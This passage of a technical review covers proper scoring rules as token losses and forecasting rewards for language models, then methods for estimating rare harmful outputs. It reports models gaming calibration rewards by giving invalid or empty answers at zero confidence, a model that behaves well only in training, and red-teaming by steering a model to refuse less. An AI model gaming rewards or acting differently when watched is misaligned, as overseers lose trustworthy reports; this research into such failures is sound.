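Setting α = 2 gives Brier loss, apart from a constant. As α approaches 1, the loss approaches log loss, apart from a constant and a scale factor. For two outcomes, the weight function is proportional to c^(α−2) + (1 − c)^(α−2). A threshold of 0.01 has 3.9 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5 at α = 1.5, 25 times the weight under log loss, and the same weight under Brier loss.

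Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the English–German Transformer and LLaMA-7B with values of α from 1.5 to 2.5. Brier loss, at α = 2, was the most reliable choice. Translation quality usually fell noticeably above 2 and stayed competitive below it. Above 2, the loss gives the extreme thresholds even less weight than Brier loss does, so the drop fits the idea that some attention to small probabilities is useful. The drop could equally be due to the gradients for unlikely tokens, which are even weaker than under Brier loss.

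Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define the same family but test only Brier loss. They trained three models with between about 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared the generated text with human text on four data sets using MAUVE, a score that is higher when the two are more alike. Brier loss scored lower than log loss in eight of the twelve comparisons, higher in two and the same in two. Most of the gaps were small compared with the standard errors, which were as high as 0.05. The smallest model had the clearest gaps, scoring 0.71 with Brier loss and 0.83 with log loss on WikiText-2.

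Unlike Shao and colleagues, they sampled from the model's full distribution, which exposes errors in small probabilities that beam search hides. This may be why Brier loss did worse here, though the models and data also differed.

The ranking changed when Cen and colleagues applied their main proposal, which is to insert random synonyms into the preceding text, both in training and when the model writes. Brier loss then scored higher than log loss in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The models' capacity and the two losses were the same as before, so limited capacity alone cannot explain the original ranking. Cen and colleagues do not state whether the models started from pretrained weights, which makes their results harder to compare with those on fine-tuning.

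*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares a wider set of proper scores, including two from the beta family, but uses them as rewards rather than token losses.

### Losses that ignore unlikely tokens

The largest study of alternative token losses is about losses that are not proper. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models and tested them on 27 benchmarks in seven domains. They used the family

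(1 − q^α)/α,

where q is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. As α approaches 0, this becomes log loss. At α = 1 it is 1 − q, which has the same gradient as −q, the loss they studied most. The derivative with respect to the right token's logit has size q^α(1 − q), so for α = 1 it almost vanishes when q is small.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* orders tasks by how well the model already predicts the training text. The table gives examples from three parts of that range. Scores are average accuracy for mathematics and medicine, and the share of exact answers for puzzles in which letters are drawn using other characters.

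| Task and model | Average probability of training tokens beforehand | Log loss | −q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

The loss −q did better than log loss where the model was already strong, about equally well where it was moderately strong, and much worse where it was weak. Results in other domains followed the same pattern. The loss −q did better on programming but worse on instructions in languages with little training data.

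#### Why −q is not a proper loss

With two outcomes, the loss 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gave the observed token, is the absolute error between forecast and outcome, which is not proper. It is not proper with more tokens either. If token i has true probability ηᵢ, the expected value of −q is −Σᵢ ηᵢqᵢ, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely token. Brier loss avoids this with an extra term, Σⱼ qⱼ², which penalizes concentrating the forecast on one token.

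*Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin, 2026) gives the exact optimum for a model with unlimited capacity when α is between 0 and 1. The optimal forecast is proportional to ηᵢ^(1/(1−α)), which sharpens the true distribution, so more capacity would only bring the model closer to a wrong answer. At α = 0.5, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so an outcome with a 1% chance against a single alternative gets a forecast of about 0.01%.

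The results of Li and colleagues are therefore evidence about the effect of ignoring unlikely tokens in fine-tuning. They do not compare proper losses or show what a capacity-limited model would do under Brier loss.

They also tested log loss on only those tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 20%. On mathematics it did about as well as −q, scoring 38.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Since this loss keeps the ordinary log gradient for the remaining tokens, most of the gain seems to come from leaving out the unlikely ones. This loss is not proper either, because the model does not update on a token with a forecast of 10% when it occurs, but still lowers that forecast whenever a token with a forecast of at least 20% occurs.

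In a more detailed test with a smaller mathematics model, most of the harm from log loss came from the least probable tenth of the tokens. Many of those may have been errors in the training solutions or arbitrary choices of wording. A strong model can ignore them without lowering its score when the benchmark checks only the answer. But in the letter puzzles, nearly all the correct tokens start out improbable, so a model that ignores improbable tokens has almost nothing to learn from.

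Training with the loss −q failed on the puzzles because optimisation stopped short of the minimum. Minimising −q means maximising the average probability of the training tokens, yet training with log loss reached a higher average on the same data. Brier loss has a similarly weak gradient for unlikely tokens and might get stuck in the same way, although Li and colleagues did not test it.

Limited capacity is a poor explanation for the gains in mathematics. If it were the cause, we would expect the gap between the losses to shrink as models grew, but Li and colleagues found that the advantage of −q was larger at 32 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Their theoretical result also concerns the path of training, since it compares how fast two losses improve the model at the first instant of fine-tuning.

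*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) weights the log loss on each token by a power of the model's current probability q for that token. If the weight is held constant during differentiation, a power of one gives exactly the gradient of −q.

#### A restriction on form

Gushchin and colleagues give a clearer example of a restricted model whose optimum depends on the loss. A diffusion language model fills in several blanks in each pass. It gives each blank its own distribution and treats the blanks in that pass as independent, however many parameters it has.

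Suppose two blanks should read "I am" with probability 40%, "he is" with 30% and "she is" with 30%, and a model fills each blank independently. Under log loss, the best such model gets the probabilities right for each blank, but 48% of its completions are ungrammatical, such as "I is". Suppose the loss is instead (1 − q^α)/α, where q is the probability the model gives to the whole completion. At α = 0.5, the best model chooses "he" or "she" for the first blank and always "is" for the second. Its completions are always grammatical, but it never produces "I am", the most likely one. At α = 1, the best model produces only "I am".

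Without the restriction on form, the optimum at α = 0.5 would have kept all three completions. The loss is improper, so it would still have sharpened the distribution, but it drops a valid completion entirely only because of the restriction.

To see whether this helps in practice, Gushchin and colleagues continued training one model with several versions of the loss and tested it on GSM8K. When the model fills in a solution in only four passes, it must predict many tokens at once, so the assumption that they are independent does more harm. With four passes, a strong version of the whole-completion loss solved 34.6% of problems, a mild version 8.1%, and the best loss applied to each token separately 19.9%. With sixteen passes, the strong and mild versions both solved about 41%, while an intermediate version solved 49.2%. The strong version's advantage over the mild one disappeared with more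 passes, which suggests that the advantage came from the model's independence assumption. Each figure comes from a single training run.

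## What happens when a proper score is used as a reward

A language model can also state a probability in its answer, such as a 30% chance that a bill will pass. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program calculates a reward for it, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. If the reward is minus a proper loss, calculated once the outcome is known, the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability given its evidence. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used minus the Brier loss as the reward to train a model on questions about future events.

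### From a score to a training signal

The model states its probability as text, so training cannot adjust it through a single logit, as it can with a token loss. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The signal therefore depends on the gaps between the rewards of different forecasts. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% receives 2.30 more reward than one of 1% under log loss, while 60% receives only 0.18 more than 50%. Under Brier loss, the same gaps are 0.17 and 0.09. The first gap is about 13 times the second under log loss, but only about twice the second under Brier loss.

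When a proper score is used as a reward, the wrong forecast often scores better on a single question. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. If it happens, a forecast of 95% has a Brier loss of 0.0025, while a forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the losses are 0.90 and 0.49. The 70% forecast has the lower average loss, 0.21 against 0.27, but the 95% forecast gets the higher reward on 70% of such questions. The model therefore needs training on many questions to learn to state true probabilities.

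### Five rewards compared

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five strictly proper losses as rewards. They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events (for example, whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026), using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and the outcomes came from later articles. The answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions.

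They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using rank-32 adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Each run had 200 steps, with eight answers per question, and only the reward differed between runs. Besides log, Brier and spherical loss, they used two members of the beta family: Beta(2,8), whose weight function peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, and Beta(8,8), whose weight is concentrated around 50%.

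In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across ten bins. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not.

| Reward | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **0.5132** | **0.0434** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
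| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |

As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, always answering 50% gives a Brier loss of 0.25. Always answering 28.5% would give 0.204 on these questions, so the untrained model already had some skill. Training improved it under all five rewards. The log-trained and Brier-trained models differ in Brier loss by about one-fortieth of what either gained from training.

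Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because its weight function puts so little weight on low probabilities. Whether or not an event happens, the rewards for forecasts of 1% and 10% differ by less than 0.01% of the full range, so training hardly distinguishes between them. Most of these events were unlikely, so a good forecaster needs to make such distinctions.

The table shows one training run per reward. Turtel and colleagues then ran the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, and the order on Brier loss reversed, with averages of 0.1651 for log and 0.1662 for Brier. Individual runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the seed affected Brier loss more than the reward did. The log reward's advantage on log loss is better supported. All three log runs, at 0.510 to 0.518, beat all three Brier runs, at 0.520 to 0.527. If the reward made no difference, that would happen one time in 20.

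### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier loss for different reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to separate these reasons, using forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the rest of the variation, as when a model gives 20% and then 40% for the same question with the same evidence.

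The method assumes that normally distributed variables underlie the forecasts, and it estimates how much each part contributes to the expected Brier loss. The next table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated loss. A negative number means that the part got worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
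| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Log and Brier training both cut the estimated loss by about 10%, mainly by reducing bias. The log-trained model gained more from lower noise, and the Brier-trained model gained more from information. The runs with three seeds showed the same contrast. Brier training was 2.5 points ahead on information, 2.3 points behind on noise and 1.2 points behind on bias. The fitted model gives each of these differences a probability above 99.9%, but that figure depends on its assumptions and on only three runs per reward.

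The weight functions may explain the difference in noise. If forecasts scatter around a true probability η with variance s², the expected loss rises by about ½ω(η)s². Under log loss, the same scatter raises the expected loss about five times as much at a probability of 5% as at 50%, while under Brier loss the increase is the same at both. Because so many of the events were unlikely, the log reward may have suppressed scatter more than the Brier reward did.

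The difference in information may be due more to answer length. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as many tokens per answer as the log-trained one, and the two models with the longest answers, Brier and Beta(8,8), also gained the most information. These models may have extracted more from the articles by reasoning longer. Since the reward led to the longer answers, this would be an indirect effect of the reward.

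Noise matters less to a user who can combine several forecasts. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers in their main runs, the Brier-trained model's Brier loss fell by 0.0038 to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's fell by 0.0026 to 0.1627. They suggest that a low-noise model may suit users who act on a single forecast.

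### Whether limited capacity explains the differences

Turtel and colleagues did not vary the size of the model or its adapters, so they did not test whether limited capacity caused the differences. Their results give some reason to doubt that it did. If every run had found the best model for its reward within the available capacity, each model should have had the lowest loss on its own measure, apart from sampling error. The log-trained and Brier-trained models did, but the spherical and Beta(2,8) models came third on their own measures, and the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five on its measure.

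Unfinished training is a likely reason. If a batch is 32 questions, 200 steps cover 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set. All the rewards shared one set of hyperparameters, which may have suited some better than others. Repeating the runs with more steps and with larger adapters would help distinguish the effects of unfinished training from those of limited capacity.

The experiment is also weak evidence about very rare events. The program clipped forecasts to the range 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring them, which caps the log loss at about 6.9 and leaves it proper but not strictly proper. A forecast of one in a million gets the same reward as one in a thousand, so the model has no incentive to distinguish risks below 0.1%, where unclipped log loss differs most from Brier loss.

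*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly different safeguard makes log loss improper. This safeguard puts a floor of 0.1% under the probability of the observed outcome but no ceiling on high probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05%. If it happens, forecasts of 0.05% and zero receive the same loss, because the floor applies to both. If it does not happen, the forecast of zero receives the lower loss. Forecasting zero therefore reduces the expected loss, but only by about 0.0005 nats.

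### Other forecasters trained with log and Brier rewards

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a news archive and then forecast events from a prediction market, many with more than two possible outcomes. At the same point in training, the model trained with the Brier reward had a Brier loss of 0.673 (on the general formula's scale, up to 2) and a log loss of 1.515. The model trained with the log reward had a Brier loss of 0.687 and a log loss of 1.542, so it did worse even on log loss, unlike in the runs with three seeds.

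This contradiction is weak because each figure comes from one run and the comparison was incidental to another test. The log-trained model also gave 13 unusable answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the Brier-trained one. Each unusable answer counted as the worst possible forecast, which accounts for roughly 30% of the gap in Brier loss and 60% of the gap in log loss.

The forecasting company Mantic used about 10,000 questions to train the same base model that Turtel and colleagues used. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training was more stable with Brier loss than with log loss. It suggests that a bounded reward may make the gradient estimates less variable, but gives no figures for the comparison.

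#### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Ye and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which normally subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division affected the Brier loss far more than the choice between a log and a Brier reward did. It raised the Brier loss from 0.673 to 0.763 under the Brier reward, and from 0.687 to 0.779 under the log reward. It did not significantly change the share of questions on which the model's top choice was right.

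They prove that for large groups, the division has the same effect on the forecast as replacing each outcome's true probability ηₖ with a probability proportional to ηₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the spread of the group's rewards when outcome k occurs.

For a yes-or-no event, this formula makes the forecast drift towards 0 or 1 when the group's forecasts are close together. Under any smooth proper loss, the reward changes (1 − q)/q times as fast with the forecast q if the event happens as it does if the event doesn't. At a forecast of 10%, an event that happens therefore pushes the forecast nine times as hard as one that doesn't, which balances the fact that such events happen only one time in ten. The reward spreads have the same ratio, so dividing by them makes the pushes equally strong. The forecast then moves towards the more common outcome, as it would under absolute error.

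Turtel and colleagues and Mantic both left out the division. Subtracting the average is harmless, because it preserves the expected direction of the update.

#### Learning what to read

Ye and colleagues prove that when a model searches for its own evidence, its regret is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap, both of which a proper reward penalises. The information gap is between the best forecast from everything available and the best forecast from what the model read. The reporting gap is between the best forecast from what it read and the forecast it stated.

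One experiment separated improvement in finding evidence from improvement in using it, by giving the articles found by one model to another. Articles found by the trained model lowered the Brier loss by 0.011 to 0.016 for four models that read them, including two from other companies. Given the same articles, the trained model had a loss about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Most of the improvement on these tests therefore came from better use of the evidence.

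### Scores in a practice game

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses scores to improve a model's stated confidence without changing its parameters. The model plays 50 rounds of a multiple-choice quiz, stating its confidence each time and receiving a score. A record of the game then goes into the prompt before each test question. Under their log rule, a right answer at 99% confidence earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 187.

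They compared this log rule with a linear one on two models and two sets of questions, using five seeds. The log rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons (four measures for each combination of model and question set). The average gaps were 0.011 in calibration error and 0.007 in Brier loss, both within one standard deviation. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin give at least 11 heads about 10% of the time, and these comparisons were not even independent.

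The result does not conflict with that of Turtel and colleagues, because the score determines how the parameters change in reinforcement learning, whereas here the model only reads it. Under either scoring rule, the model also sees a record of every right and wrong answer, the average confidence and accuracy so far, and a label such as "overconfident".

The linear rule is also not proper, although Fang and colleagues describe it as strictly proper. With four options, it adds c − 0.25 for a right answer at confidence c and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. Apart from a term that depends only on the outcome, this score equals minus the absolute error, so the best report is the highest or lowest confidence allowed. The two rules gave similar results, which suggests that the models were not working out the best strategy from the scores.

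### When the model also chooses the answer

In the forecasting experiments, the question fixes the event that the model predicts. When a model answers a question and then states its confidence, the event is that its own answer is right, so the model chooses the event by choosing its answer. A proper loss alone then doesn't prevent useless answers. If the reward is only minus the Brier loss, a model can answer "banana" to every question with 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

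Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward of 1 for a right answer. The total reward is then 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. For any given answer, the best confidence is still the true chance p of being right, since the extra reward does not depend on q. With that confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

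which rises with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

With log loss in place of Brier loss, the expected reward is p minus the entropy of p, which can fall as p rises:

| Chance that the answer is right | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss only | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness and Brier loss | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
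| Correctness and log loss | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

When the reward combines correctness with log loss, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.19 if it gives that answer and reports 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so giving the best answer is better only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

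Damani and colleagues prove the general condition. Write λ for the reward for a right answer. A more accurate answer never earns less if, at every confidence p,

ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p) ≤ λ.

For Brier loss the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For log loss it is log[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. With λ = 10, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than the best one only if the best one has less than about a 0.012% chance of being right. Clipping the confidence at 0.001 and 0.999 bounds the left side at 6.9, so a λ of 6.9 satisfies the condition.

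A bounded loss is not enough, because its scale also matters. If we double the Brier loss and keep λ at 1, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative for any answer that is less than 50% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. Qwen2.5-7B received up to five past draws and had to guess the next one. The prompt allowed an invalid answer of −1 with zero confidence. With log loss, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, which produced perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. With Brier loss, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

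The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. These are the results for three rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and log loss | 59.5% | 0.07 |

Adding either loss greatly improved calibration. Accuracy was lower with log loss, as the theory predicts, but the gap is small and could have other causes. Damani and colleagues think that whether a model learns to exploit the reward depends on the data and the model's size.

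They also trained a model on the Brier loss alone, starting from one already trained for correctness. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output that assessed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

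## How to find the errors a model has kept, including on rare dangerous inputs

Suppose that one in 10,000 messages to a chatbot is a dangerous request, and a detector estimates the probability that each message is dangerous. A detector that outputs 0.0001 for every message cannot distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, yet its log loss is only 0.0010 nats and its Brier loss only 0.0001. It is also perfectly calibrated, because its forecast always equals the overall frequency.

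Almost every message is harmless, so even a useless forecast has a low average loss. A detector's loss is therefore informative only when compared with the loss of the constant forecast. For example, suppose two detectors each screen the same million messages, of which 100 are dangerous. The broad detector forecasts a 45% risk for 200 messages, 90 of which are dangerous. The narrow detector forecasts a 100% risk for 50 messages, all of which are dangerous. Each gives the remaining messages their correct average risk, which is 0.001% for the broad detector and 0.005% for the narrow one.

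| Detector | Dangerous messages flagged | Log loss per million messages | Brier loss per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1,021 | 100 |
| Broad | 90 | 263 | 60 |
| Narrow | 50 | 545 | 50 |

The broad detector removes 74% of the constant detector's log loss and 40% of its Brier loss. The narrow detector removes 47% and 50%, respectively.

### Score the model with several proper losses

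Log loss ranks the broad detector first and Brier loss ranks the narrow one first. Both are calibrated, so a calibration test on all the messages would not distinguish them. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2014) proves that such reversals cannot happen if one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use models that are correct for the information they have, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. Here the first condition fails, because each detector makes a distinction that the other misses.

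Patton simulates an economic series in which each value depends on the previous five. Models that use the last one, two or five values rank in the same order under a whole family of losses, because each makes the best possible forecast from the values it uses. Patton also compares real inflation forecasts from surveys of professional forecasters and consumers. The professionals did better under squared error, but the consumers did better under a loss that penalized errors in one direction more heavily. Patton also cites a 2013 example by Merkle and Steyvers in which the ranking of forecasts for yes-or-no events depends on the choice of proper loss.

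Brier score and log loss can rank two forecasts in opposite orders because log loss depends on the direction of an error as well as its size. When the true probability is 0.7, log loss is lower for a forecast of 0.6 than for one of 0.8, although both miss by the same amount. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that when two forecasts miss by the same amount, log loss is generally lower for the more uncertain one, and that it can be lower even when the more uncertain forecast is further from the truth. If a message has a 2% chance of being dangerous, a forecast of 4.5% has a larger Brier regret than one of 0.1% (0.00063 against 0.00036) but a smaller log regret (0.009 nats against 0.041). Someone who reviews every message with a forecast above 1% would be much better off with the 4.5% forecast, because the 0.1% forecast would leave the message unreviewed.

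Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should name one loss in advance, because averaging several scores can hide the model that is best on the loss that matters. Other losses are still useful for diagnosis. If one of them reverses the ranking of two models, that is a sign that neither model is better for every user, and the next step is to find out which users each model is better for.

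### Plot the loss threshold by threshold

Every proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of decision costs over thresholds, and a Murphy diagram plots those costs without the weights. At each threshold c, it shows the average cost to a user who acts when the forecast is above c, with a false alarm costing c and a miss costing 1 − c. Patton credits Ehm and co-authors (2016) with the mathematics that turns this plot into a test. If one model's curve is never above the other's, its average loss is no higher under any proper loss. If the curves cross, each model has the lower average loss under some proper losses.

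The costs for the three detectors, per million messages, are:

| Threshold | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 99 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Broad | 11 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Narrow | 50 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 5 |

The curves for the broad and narrow detectors cross at a threshold of about 27%. A team that sends suspicious messages to a human reviewer might act at 1%, where the broad detector's loss is less than a quarter of the narrow one's. A system that closes accounts automatically might act only at 90%. The broad detector's forecasts never exceed 45%, so at that threshold it is as useless as the constant one.

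For rare events the horizontal axis should be logarithmic, because a linear axis squeezes most of the interesting thresholds against the left edge. The curve also needs error bars. If a test set contains only ten dangerous messages, missing one more of them moves the curve at low thresholds by a tenth of the constant detector's loss.

### Break the results down by group

A Murphy diagram still averages over inputs. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages are in a language that was rare in the training data, and they include 40 of the 50 dangerous messages that the narrow detector misses. The detector gives each of the 10,000 messages a risk of 0.005%, so it predicts 0.5 dangerous messages in a group that contains 40. It predicts about 50 among the other unflagged messages, which contain 10. The two errors cancel, so the detector looks calibrated overall.

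Testing calibration within groups exposes the problem. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) defines a model as calibrated within groups if, among inputs that share both a forecast and a group, the observed frequency equals the forecast. This is ordinary calibration when one group contains every input, and it requires the true probability everywhere when each input has its own group. Between these extremes, the test can find only errors that don't cancel out within the groups someone thought to define.

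The first groupings worth trying are by how often similar inputs occurred in training and by how much harm a mistake would do. Frequency matters because fitting rare inputs lowers a restricted model's training loss least. Harm matters because a detector that misses 45 requests for insults and five for weapons has the same overall miss rate as one with those numbers reversed, so the most serious category needs its own count even when that count is small.

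The usual calibration error, averaged over bins, is a poor guide here. With ten equal bins, a detector that outputs zero for every message has an error of only 0.0001. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic say the measure is also sensitive to where the bins are drawn and how a model's forecasts are distributed, so it can rank models incorrectly. Their alternative compares the predicted and actual distributions at each forecast, and it ranked models more consistently in their experiments. For a rare danger, a table of expected and observed counts in each group may be enough.

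### How many trials a low failure rate needs

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

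Even a failure rate of one in a million may not be reassuring. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, more than 2,500 of them would fail each day.

Estimating a rate takes more trials than bounding it. With k observed failures, the relative error is roughly 1/√k, so ten failures leave an uncertainty of about 30%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses reference probabilities estimated from 4.3 billion samples each. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about 4.3 times on average in that many samples, which gives a relative error of 48%.

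The bound applies only to the inputs the trials were drawn from. Ten thousand responses to one prompt provide little evidence about other prompts, and responses to ordinary prompts provide little evidence about prompts from users who are trying to cause a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) raises the harder case of a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training and behaves well only in training.

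Language models usually choose their words at random, so testing one response per prompt can also miss a failure that the prompt would eventually produce. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first generated one response to each request by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 responses to each.

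| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models by harmfulness can change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

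The last column depends heavily on the program that judged the responses. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would give 63% of requests at least one apparent failure, even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. People should therefore check the flagged responses by hand, which is feasible because there are few of them.

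### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several newer methods estimate a failure rate from far fewer trials than direct sampling needs. Wu and Hilton tested such methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model given random text would rank a particular token as most likely. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

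One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then weights each input by how much less likely it was under the original distribution. If 20% of the altered samples show the event, and each was 2,000 times less likely originally, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The other approach split each of the network's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Both beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best.

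Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a proper loss whose regret is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The regret depends only on p/q, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. The weight function is 1/c², which is even steeper near zero than that of log loss. An estimate ten times too low has a regret of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a regret of 1.4.

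This loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events because it never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead changed the weight function to 1/(c + s)^α, where s is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count about equally, and a new method of theirs did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. Wu and Hilton's recombination method tends to overestimate, so it overtook the new method at α = 2, where underestimates count for more. The choice of proper loss therefore also affects how methods for finding rare errors rank. All of these results come from very small models and single tokens.

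#### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that deployed models would produce a harmful output for each query. They used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more queries. Their method assumes that −ln p falls as a power of n, where p is the probability for the worst of n queries. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, −ln p has fallen by a third. Each further tenfold increase in n should again cut it by a third, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

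They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the worst ones.

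Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, so they would not cover attackers who adapt to the model.

#### Making the failure more common

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a given request. They used importance sampling, drawing responses from a copy of the model that they made less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

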